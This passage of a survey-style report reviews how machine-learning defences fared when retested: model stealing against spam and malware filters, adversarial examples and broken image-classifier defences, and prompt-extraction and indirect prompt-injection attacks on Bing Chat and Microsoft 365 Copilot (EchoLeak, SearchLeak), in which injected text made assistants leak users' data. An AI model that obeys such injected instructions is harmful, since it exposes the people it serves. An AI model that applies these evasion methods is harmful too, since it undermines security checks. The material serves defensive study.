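The second case from 2019 involved Proofpoint Email Protection, which wrote spam scores into the hidden headers of emails. According to MITRE, researchers sent many messages through the system, collected these scores and used them to build a copy of the scoring model. They could then use the copy to learn what kinds of text received favourable scores.

This resembles the probing that Lowd and Meek studied in 2005, but their hypothetical spammer saw only whether each message passed. A numerical score gives a spammer much more information per message, because it also shows how far the message was from the threshold.

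Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes the practical importance of the attack. According to Proofpoint, the copied score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam, and it played no part in detecting malware. The company also said that most customers used a newer system that updated its scoring in real time for each recipient. Proofpoint added that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copied model might soon be out of date. The response does not include a test of the attack against the complete product.

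Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to non-existent recipients before it reached other servers, which could return it to the sender with the scores attached. Customers could also remove the scores from all headers, though this made the filter's decisions harder to inspect. Both measures limit what an attacker can learn without making the model harder to fool.

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), published in the US national vulnerability database on 30 March 2020, now links to the ATLAS case study. It classifies the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", which poorly describes a product that revealed its scores to outsiders. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as 3.7 ("low") on the newer version of the standard scale and 4.3 ("medium") on the older one.

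The Proofpoint flaw received a CVE number, but the Cylance bypass did not, even though it let known malware run and had more direct consequences for security. A count of CVE entries would therefore miss the Cylance bypass.

### Evidence from the 2026 catalogue

The CERT Coordination Center expected the method used against Cylance to reveal weaknesses in other security products too. A case study in MITRE's July 2026 data file gives this some support. Researchers trained a substitute for Kaspersky's malware detector on the detector's own verdicts, then altered malicious files to fool the substitute. Most of the altered files also got past the real detector.

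The 2026 file still lists evading AI-based security software, including malware detectors, as a separate tactic, so MITRE continues to treat such attacks as relevant. It gives no success rates against products now on sale. The Cylance and Proofpoint cases concern software from 2019, so they do not show whether current filters are harder to evade.

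## Image classifiers: which defences failed when tested again, and which lasted

SE Labs retested the Cylance fix once, at the company's request. Defences for image classifiers have a much fuller record, because most of their developers are researchers who publish their methods, and other researchers then attack them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Two approaches, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, have lasted, but both protect only against small changes to an image and need a lot of computation.

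### Small changes that alter the label

An adversarial example for a classifier *f* is an altered image *x*′ that meets two conditions:

‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is its correct label, and ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the distance between the two images. Researchers measure this distance in several ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

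Many studies use L∞ with ε = 8/255. A computer stores a colour pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and this limit lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change that is hard to see. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 images of ten kinds of object, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains 3,072 numbers. With up to 17 values for each number, a single photograph can have about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions, so an attack has to search them efficiently.

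Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a simple classifier puts a picture's 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. An attacker lowers every number with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every number with a negative weight by the same amount. The total falls by 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 1.9, so a picture that scored 1.5 now scores −0.4 and is no longer classified as a cat. The good-word attack on spam filters relies on the same arithmetic. Neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they behave in a largely linear way, which would explain why they have the same weakness.

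To find the right changes, most attacks use the gradient, or slope, of the network's loss, a number that is large when the network gets the image wrong. For each number in the image, the gradient shows whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The most widely used method, projected gradient descent, repeats one step many times:

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ᵢ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)))

The step size is α, and Proj pulls back any number that has moved further than ε from its original value. If raising the red value of 120 increases the loss and the step size is 2, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there. An attacker needs white-box access to calculate the gradient directly.

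### Ten detectors, 2017

Early attempts to make networks classify altered images correctly mostly failed, so some researchers tried to detect such images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the ten methods in the first seven papers that proposed detectors. They tested each against an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how the defender had trained it but did not have the trained detector.

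Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. One detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks but only 81% from a stronger one, and to catch that many it had to reject 28% of unaltered photographs.

An attacker with full knowledge of the defences beat all ten. One defence trained the classifier to give altered images a separate label. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of altered images from an attacker who did not know about it. The fully informed attacker succeeded every time, and had to change the digits only about 10% more than without the defence.

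Another detector relied on a quirk of the MNIST test images. The digits sit in the middle of a black frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks changed them slightly. An attacker who knew this could leave those pixels alone. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such frame, the difference between altered and natural images disappeared.

The most resistant of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer changed. Their first informed attack failed, because the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They found that their formula for the attacker's goal was hard to optimise, rewrote it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked sound. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large,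 though still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

They had to rebuild seven of the ten methods because the original researchers had not released their code. A rebuilt defence may differ from the original in an important detail, so those results are slightly weaker evidence than results from attacking the original code would be.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak defences did not produce a strong one. Attacks designed for the combinations succeeded with only small changes to the images, and the combinations were little harder to attack than the individual defences.

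### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, selected papers more strictly, taking every defence accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no mathematical proof. This gave them nine papers, including one that proposed a way to detect altered images but did not strictly present it as a defence. Because they took the whole category, the share that failed is representative of such defences at that conference, though not necessarily across the field.

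In "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Their attacks beat six of the seven completely and the other partly, and they published the results before the conference.

A defence with obfuscated gradients hides the slope that the attack follows but leaves the weakness in place. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like the mercury in a thermometer. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A very small change to the value therefore usually makes no difference to the network, so the slope is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Many of the permitted versions of the image still fool the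 network, but the attacker needs another way to find them.

To get round this, Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real encoding but calculated the slope as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. The calculated slope was slightly wrong at each step but pointed in a useful direction over many steps. The encoding's developers had measured 50% accuracy at about 8/255 for a network without adversarial training, and the new attack reduced that accuracy to zero.

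Gradients can also fail because of randomness. One defence resized each image and added borders at random, so the gradient was different every time. Its developers called an attack over many random versions "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random versions and reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. In other defences, a long chain of calculations made the gradient vanish or grow uncontrollably. One of these was PixelDefend, which used an image-generating model to clean each picture before classifying it.

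| Defence | Method | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy when retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns colour values into ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses or reconstructs the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Changes the image's size and borders | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The studies used different images and limits, so the rows are comparable only from left to right.

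Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a hidden slope. One is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so the white-box attack has probably got stuck. Another is that random guesses find adversarial examples that a guided search misses. A third is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change, although the attacker could replace the whole picture.

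One of these signs had already appeared in the thermometer paper. On a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training, the developers' white-box attack reduced accuracy to 80%, while altered images they had made for a different network reduced it to 67%.

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation limit of about 8/255. The other's developers had reported only 16% accuracy at roughly half that limit, and the retest measured 15%. Their claim held up largely because they had tested the defence with a strong attack and reported the poor result.

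### Thirteen more defences, 2020

Developers responded by testing their defences harder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether the newer defences were more robust as a result.

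"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and beat them all. The defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so this is not a failure rate for all published defences. But the paper reports every defence selected at the start, so none was left out for withstanding the attacks.

The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255:

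| Defence | Measure | Original test | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Accuracy | 50% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Altered images detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Accuracy | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, integrated version | Accuracy | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | Accuracy | 55% | 37% |

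k-Winners Take All repeated the old mistake on purpose. In each layer, the network kept only its largest values and set the rest to zero, so that even a tiny change to the image made the loss jump. Its developers intended this to destroy the gradient, although Athalye and colleagues had already explained why that doesn't work. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall direction.

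The Odds are Odd tried to detect adversarial images by adding noise to an image and checking how much the network's scores changed. Ordinary attacks produce images that either barely cross into the wrong category or make the network unusually confident, and the detector treats both as suspicious. Tramèr and colleagues altered an image until its scores matched those of an unaltered image from another category. The detector caught between 10% and 17% of the resulting images. When they also accounted for the noise while altering the image, it caught none.

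Asymmetrical adversarial training looked much stronger, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand the retest. The defence gave each category its own detector. To beat the integrated version, an attacker has to make the network choose a wrong category and then fool that category's detector. The developers' own adaptive attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong categories at once, which wasted much of the change it was allowed to make. The retest targeted one wrong category at a time and kept the best result.

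None of the thirteen attacks needed a new technical tool. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of every defence, and all but one group, who did not reply, accepted that the attacks worked. The findings are therefore much less disputed than those on the Cylance bypass. In 2025, some of the same researchers re-evaluated language-model defences in a similar way.

The retests also show that adding a second defence to adversarial training can make a network less robust. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy, while the same kind of network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30%, also less than adversarial training alone. In both cases the developers had trained the network on images from an attack that the added defence had weakened, so the network did not learn to resist a stronger attack.

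### How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. In adversarial training, the developer minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that does the most damage. The outer part is the developer's problem of finding the weights that limit that damage on average over the training images. E stands for this average.

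A small example shows one training step. A classifier with two inputs and weights of 2 and −1 labels a picture "cat" if its score, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, is above zero. For one picture of a cat, both inputs are 0.5, so the score is 0.5. The attacker can change each input by up to 0.1.

1. **Attack the image.** The worst change lowers the first input to 0.4 and raises the second to 0.6. The score falls to 0.2.
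2. **Measure the loss.** With the common formula log(1 + e^(−score)), the loss is 0.60 on the attacked picture, compared with 0.47 on the original.
3. **Adjust the weights.** The developer moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on the attacked picture. With a learning rate of 1, they become 2.18 and −0.73.
4. **Attack again.** The same change is still the worst one, but the score is now 0.43, further from the wrong answer.

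For a neural network, nobody can calculate the worst change exactly, so developers approximate it with several steps of projected gradient descent. They must attack each image again every time they train on it, because the weights have changed since the last attack. If each attack takes seven steps, every training step must calculate the gradient about eight times, compared with once in ordinary training.

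Adversarial training does not hide the gradient, and it passed all of Athalye and colleagues' checks for a hidden one. They could follow the gradient normally and found images that fooled the network, but not enough to contradict its developers' claims. The defence therefore lasted in the sense that its claimed accuracy was about right. Under attack, it still failed on more than half of the test images, while an undefended network of a similar kind classified 95% of unaltered images correctly.

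Adversarial training has drawbacks besides the computing it requires. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, note that it reduces accuracy on ordinary images and often works poorly against kinds of attack not used in training. A network trained against small changes to every pixel may have little resistance to a large change in a few pixels. The method also doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack could always find more failures.

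### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing does offer a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published its standard form in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and gives the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the most common label has probability *p*A and the runner-up has probability *p*B. The answer then cannot change for any altered image within this L2 distance of the original:

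*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1:

*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.64

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so most of the votes must stay the same. In this example, an attacker who moves the image by 0.3 can lower the winning label's share from 90% to about 75% at worst. The attacker would have to move the image by at least 0.64 to lower the share to 50%, where another label might catch up. The calculation assumes the worst possible classifier, so no future attack can break the guarantee within that distance.

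Fu and colleagues, citing the 2018 study, list randomised smoothing among methods that they say often rely on obfuscated gradients and fail under adaptive attacks. This is misleading for the certified version, because the 2018 study left out defences with proofs. The certified radius depends on the share of votes for the winning class among noisy copies of the image, whether or not an attacker can use gradients.

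The guarantee also covers only small changes when they are spread across the whole image. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 0.64 allows a change of 163 out of 255 to a single value in a CIFAR-10 image, or about 3 out of 255 to each of its 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, far outside the guarantee. To cover that with σ = 0.5, the winning label would need about 99.98% of the votes. The limit is tighter for larger images, because the same change to every value adds up to a greater distance.

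More noise increases the radius for a given share of votes but makes the images harder to recognise. In the 2019 work, a network that sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories had a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 distance of 0.5.

Each prediction also takes many runs of the network, because the system can only estimate *p*A by sampling noisy copies of the image. It also has to allow for sampling error. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same label, a cautious estimate at 99.9% confidence puts *p*A at about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. More copies would bring the radius closer to 0.64 but would require more runs. The guarantee is only that the label will stay the same within the radius, so the system may certify a wrong label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.

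### Guidelines, AutoAttack and RobustBench

The failures led researchers to agree on better tests. In 2019, Carlini and several other researchers published evaluation guidelines. They advised developers to state a precise threat model, attack their own defence with full knowledge of it, and release their code. They also recommended checking that an attack was strong enough, for example by running it for more steps, restarting it from several random points, and plotting accuracy against the size of the change to the image.

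Tramèr and colleagues used such checks on their own attacks. When they attacked asymmetrical adversarial training with twice as many steps and ten restarts, accuracy fell by only one more percentage point. This gave them some reason to think they had come close to the defence's true accuracy under attack.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, automated part of this testing. It runs four attacks that the developer does not have to tune. Three use the gradient, and the fourth uses random search, so it can still work when a defence hides the gradient.

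An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, a way of counting that Athalye and colleagues had recommended in 2018. Suppose two attacks each fool the network on 40 out of 100 images, and 20 of those images are the same for both. Measured with either attack alone, robust accuracy would be 60%. Together the attacks fool the network on 60 images, so the correct figure is 40%.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts entries that have zero gradients, use randomness when classifying, or run an optimisation loop inside the classifier. These rules closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradients described in 2018. The main list ranks defences tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, which people can hardly see. The best entry in 2024 reached about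 75% accuracy, compared with 47% for adversarial training in the 2018 retest. The leading entries still used adversarial training, with much larger networks and extra artificial training images.

The gain is better evidence of progress than most earlier claims, because all the defences faced the same attacks. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and a developer can build a defence that does well against those but fails against others. RobustBench reduces this risk by also accepting results from stronger attacks on the listed defences.

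### Published defences as a test for AI agents

Many defences have never been independently tested. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers seldom consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so papers on attacks usually break eight or more at once. A defence may therefore have no known failures only because nobody has attacked it.

AutoAdvExBench turns this work into a test for AI agents. The agent receives a paper describing a defence, along with its code, and has to write a program that produces images that fool the defended classifier. Testers can check the result automatically by measuring the classifier's accuracy on those images.

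To find the defences, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. A naive Bayes classifier narrowed these to just over 10,000, and a language model narrowed those to 1,652. The researchers then selected by hand 211 papers that had public code and differed enough from one another. They got the code working for only 46 of them, and the rest still failed after a few hours of effort. Most failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, so they are not evidence that the defences were bad. But anyone repeating the original tests would first have to repair or rebuild the software for more than three-quarters of the 211 papers.

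Some papers described several defences or had more than one version of the code, which brought the total to 51 implementations. Carlini and colleagues added 24 defences that Google had rewritten in simple code for a self-study course. A later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher scores from newer agents:

| Agent | Original research code broken | Simplified course code broken |
|---|---|---|
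| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Best agent on research code, March 2025 version | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest combination of agents, conference version | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the course code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the defences in their original form. A test that used only the tidy course code would have missed most of that improvement. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer much from these scores about what the newest agents can do.

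The results are a poor substitute for a careful retest of any one defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used simplified versions of the defences or unsuitable settings, so an agent's success is not a definitive break. An agent's failure is even weaker evidence that a defence is robust, because the agent may have struggled with the code. The models could also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, though giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate.

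Agents can break more than a third of this collection, so the 2020 claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" now looks too strong. The project's website, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, publishes logs for individual defences and agents, so other researchers can check what each agent did.

### Image defences in 2025 and 2026

Recent retests have found the same problem in defences against other kinds of image attack. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker places in view of a camera, for example on clothes. It covers a small area, but the attacker can use any colours within it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven defences on 94,000 images containing patches. It used average precision, a score that combines how many people a detector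 finds with how many of its detections are correct.

Across eleven detectors, the patches reduced the average score to 30.7 out of 100. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5. Another reached 76.1 but took about 32 seconds per image, too slow for a self-driving car. The attackers in this main test designed their patches to fool only the detectors. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. Some patch defences come with proofs of robustness, but these apply only to patches of the size and number the developer assumed.

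Some attackers can see only the scores that a classifier gives to each label. They change an image slightly, keep the change if the score for the correct label falls relative to the others, and repeat. A recent defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), misleads them by adjusting the reported scores without changing the classifier's answer. Lowd and Meek had rejected a similar idea for spam filters because it would misdirect real mail, a problem that AAA avoids.

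The first version of AAA reversed the direction of the scores within each interval, so an image closer to being misclassified appeared further from it. An attacker could defeat this by aiming for higher scores instead of lower ones. After reviewers pointed out the problem, the developers replaced the straight-line reversal with a wave that rose in some places and fell in others. Fu and colleagues then wrote an attack that changed direction whenever it stopped making progress. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

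A proposed replacement for AAA breaks the reported scores into many short, disconnected pieces, so that neither direction is reliable. In its developers' own tests, it did better than AAA, including under adaptive attacks. But developers have often overestimated their own defences, and AAA had also been revised to resist an adaptive attack, so the replacement needs independent testing too.

Large AI models that read images are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used projected gradient descent to alter pictures until several public image-reading models misjudged them. They then gave the pictures to commercial systems whose weights they had no access to, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make a system misidentify a person or miss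 sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

In one example, a system assured the user that a drug known to cause birth defects was safe to take during pregnancy, because the photograph had been altered so that the system would identify it as something else. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this, since the model's answer is based on a mistaken reading of the picture. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used only basic techniques, some a decade old, and expect a determined attacker who tried several versions of each picture to succeed more often.

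## Attacks on chatbots and assistants in public use

Most attacks on image classifiers took place in laboratories, where researchers could repeat them and measure the results. The record is thinner for chatbots and assistants in public use, because the operator usually decides how much to publish about an attack and the fix. Four cases have enough documentation to compare:

| Case | Source of the attacker's text | Harm | Main response |
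|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users talking to the bot | Offensive tweets | Withdrawal |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Users, then web pages | Disclosure of hidden instructions, then of users' data (in tests) | Filters, a blocked website, limits on where images could load from |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An email from a stranger | Disclosure of company data (in tests) | A patch on Microsoft's servers |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Web pages, links and add-ons | Stolen passwords and unwanted commands (mostly in tests) | Software updates, and advice to limit permissions and require approval |

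Microsoft ran the system in the first three cases, so the sequence partly reflects one company's experience. Users also continued to jailbreak chatbots themselves throughout the later period.

### Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated a 19-year-old woman and used people's replies to refine the way it talked, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*. Within hours it was repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

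The attack on Tay needed no disclosure because the tweets were public. On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made "a coordinated effort" to abuse Tay's commenting skills. On Friday Peter Lee, a vice-president at Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The post is now one of 28 reports on Tay in the AI Incident Database.

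Microsoft described the abuse of Tay as organised, which is another reason to doubt Scott and Yampolskiy's classification of the failure as "accidental". The description does not show whether users poisoned the model, because "commenting skills" could refer to what Tay had learned or to its "repeat after me" function.

Withdrawing Tay stopped the offensive tweets at once, but it also meant that nobody found out whether a smaller change would have been enough, such as removing the repeat function or keeping strangers' messages out of the training data. Microsoft later released another chatbot, Zo. Because Zo was a different system, its record would be weak evidence about how to repair Tay.

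### Bing Chat's hidden instructions

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got it to reveal its hidden instructions. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reports that they included a code name, "Sydney", and an order not to disclose it. On 9 February another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same text by a different method, so the chatbot had probably not invented it. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the text was genuine.

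By Friday, Liu's original request had stopped working. He told Ars Technica he would be very surprised if Microsoft had done more than slightly adjust a content filter. He then tried another method and got the instructions again.

Public records seldom show an attack, an apparent fix and a way round it within a single week. However, the evidence for the fix is indirect, because Liu inferred it from one request that no longer worked, and a chatbot can answer the same request differently at different times. The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 473 and has only this one report on it, so there is little to check the report against.

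Soon afterwards Microsoft limited conversations with Bing Chat to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. The reason given in Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* is that very long sessions could confuse the model. A historian could easily mistake the limit for a defence against attacks, because a short conversation also gives an attacker less room to manipulate the model.

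Microsoft later raised the limit to eight turns. By then, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, it had also added tags to help the model distinguish the user's words from search results and its own replies. The tags seem to have been meant to fix strange answers, but Microsoft later used the same idea, separating trusted from untrusted text, to defend against prompt injection.

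### Instructions on a web page

Liu and von Hagen typed their own requests, but in indirect prompt injection an assistant picks up the attacker's instructions from a web page or document. Kai Greshake and colleagues published a paper on this form of attack in early 2023. Attacks on image classifiers usually need an optimisation method, but they pointed out that ordinary sentences can be enough to steer a language model. They also warned that companies were connecting these models to search engines and other software without adequate safeguards.

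Greshake told Vice that his group gained access to Bing Chat only after releasing the paper, and then tried the paper's techniques on it. With the user's permission, Bing Chat could read pages open in Microsoft's Edge browser. The researchers prepared a page whose instructions made the chatbot seek personal information from the user and send it to an attacker. Greshake explains in *Turning Bing Chat into a Data Pirate* that the user did not have to ask about the page, only to use Bing Chat while it was open. The programmer Simon Willison publicised the demonstration around 1 March, about three weeks after Bing Chat's launch, and called it "a really clever attack" in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*.

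Microsoft then stopped Bing Chat from reading anything on GitHub Pages, the free hosting service that the researchers used. This disabled their demonstration but also blocked the service's harmless pages. It would not have stopped an attacker who put the same instructions on another site.

*Bing Chat*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a way to make Microsoft's chatbot leak data. Its writer reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and on 15 June, 68 days later, Microsoft told him it had a fix in place. He repeated his earlier attacks and none of them worked. He attributed this partly to a new content security policy, a list of the addresses from which a browser may load content. The policy let the chatbot's page load images from only a few Bing addresses, so an injected instruction could no longer use an image from the attacker's server to carry data out.

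This kind of remedy blocks the route the data escapes through but leaves the model as easy to fool as before. The retest was static, so it could not show whether an adaptive attack would get around the policy.

By 2024 Microsoft's products for other developers reflected the same shift in concern from attacks by users to attacks by third parties. On 28 March 2024 Zarfati (2024) announced that Microsoft was renaming its jailbreak detection tool Prompt Shields and extending it to indirect attacks, which come from third parties. The same announcement introduced Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that a model can tell it from the user's instructions. Microsoft considers indirect attacks the greater risk because they can give outsiders access to privileged information.

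### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that attackers could steal data from it by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions, and put confidential information into a web address. The employee's software then contacted that address automatically, sending the information to the attackers.

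The attack needed no click, and the attacker needed no access to Copilot. The flaw became known as EchoLeak and received the number CVE-2025-32711.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January, and Microsoft had begun work on a fix by April and deployed it on its own servers in May. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June, about five months after its discovery. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

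The only known attackers to use the EchoLeak flaw were the researchers who reported it. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling it the first known case in which prompt injection was "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in production. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, it would be an "issue" rather than an "incident" because it caused no known harm.

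EchoLeak got past three defences: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a content security policy. The policy blocked unknown addresses but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch a page from anywhere. Copilot's answer sent the data to the Teams service, which passed it on to the attacker. A similar policy had stopped the earlier attacks on Bing Chat. EchoLeak does not prove that the 2023 fix had failed, because the two products were different, but it does show that such a policy can let data out if any service it allows can forward requests to other addresses.

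### What Microsoft changed

The public evidence on the fix is second-hand. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft "reportedly" added options to keep Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. They also mention a change that removes certain links and embedded images from outside content. They note that the first measure may make the assistant miss something the user needs in an outside email.

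In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) described its general approach to indirect prompt injection, without mentioning EchoLeak. It does not rely on blocking every injection, and instead tries to design systems so that a successful one does no harm. Three of its measures work in this way:

- Companies can label sensitive files and restrict Copilot's use of them.
- Microsoft blocks known routes for leaking data, such as untrusted links and images.
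- Some actions need the user's consent. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the user has to send it.

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as a classifier that catches most injections, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The guarantee covers only that attack. Copilot's content security policy was a deterministic rule, and in EchoLeak it seems to have worked exactly as written, since the browser contacted only an approved address. Microsoft also advises other developers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design their systems to contain it.

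The official vulnerability record adds little about the fix for EchoLeak. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US national vulnerability database. Only Microsoft judged that an attack could affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data.

Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, the record has no version number for the flawed software or the repaired one. Researchers can download an old image classifier and attack it again, but they can't do that with the Copilot of January 2025. Some fields in the record can also mislead. In November 2026 an automated estimate of the chance of exploitation within the next 30 days was still about 7%, although Microsoft had deployed the fix 18 months earlier.

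### Similar attacks on Copilot after EchoLeak

Another Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-59252, appeared in October 2025. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) gives it the same title and score (9.3) as EchoLeak's record, and lists it as not exploited. The GCVE (2025) entry names the Word version of Copilot as the affected product. The official description is a single sentence that would fit EchoLeak almost as well. It does not explain how the attack worked, so readers cannot tell whether it got around the earlier fix or used an unrelated weakness.

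The evidence is much better for a flaw that the security company Varonis disclosed on 15 June 2026. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that one click on a genuine Microsoft link was enough to make Copilot search the victim's data and send out what it found. Copilot could reach emails, meeting details, company files and one-time login codes.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains why the safeguards failed. One safeguard made Copilot's output harmless only after Copilot had finished writing, but the browser acted on the output before then. The content security policy again blocked unknown addresses but allowed requests to Bing, and a Bing service could fetch the attacker's address. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and reported no evidence of malicious use.

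In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the data left through a Microsoft service that the policy allowed. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that when a flaw is reported, it also looks for variants, but SearchLeak suggests that it missed at least one.

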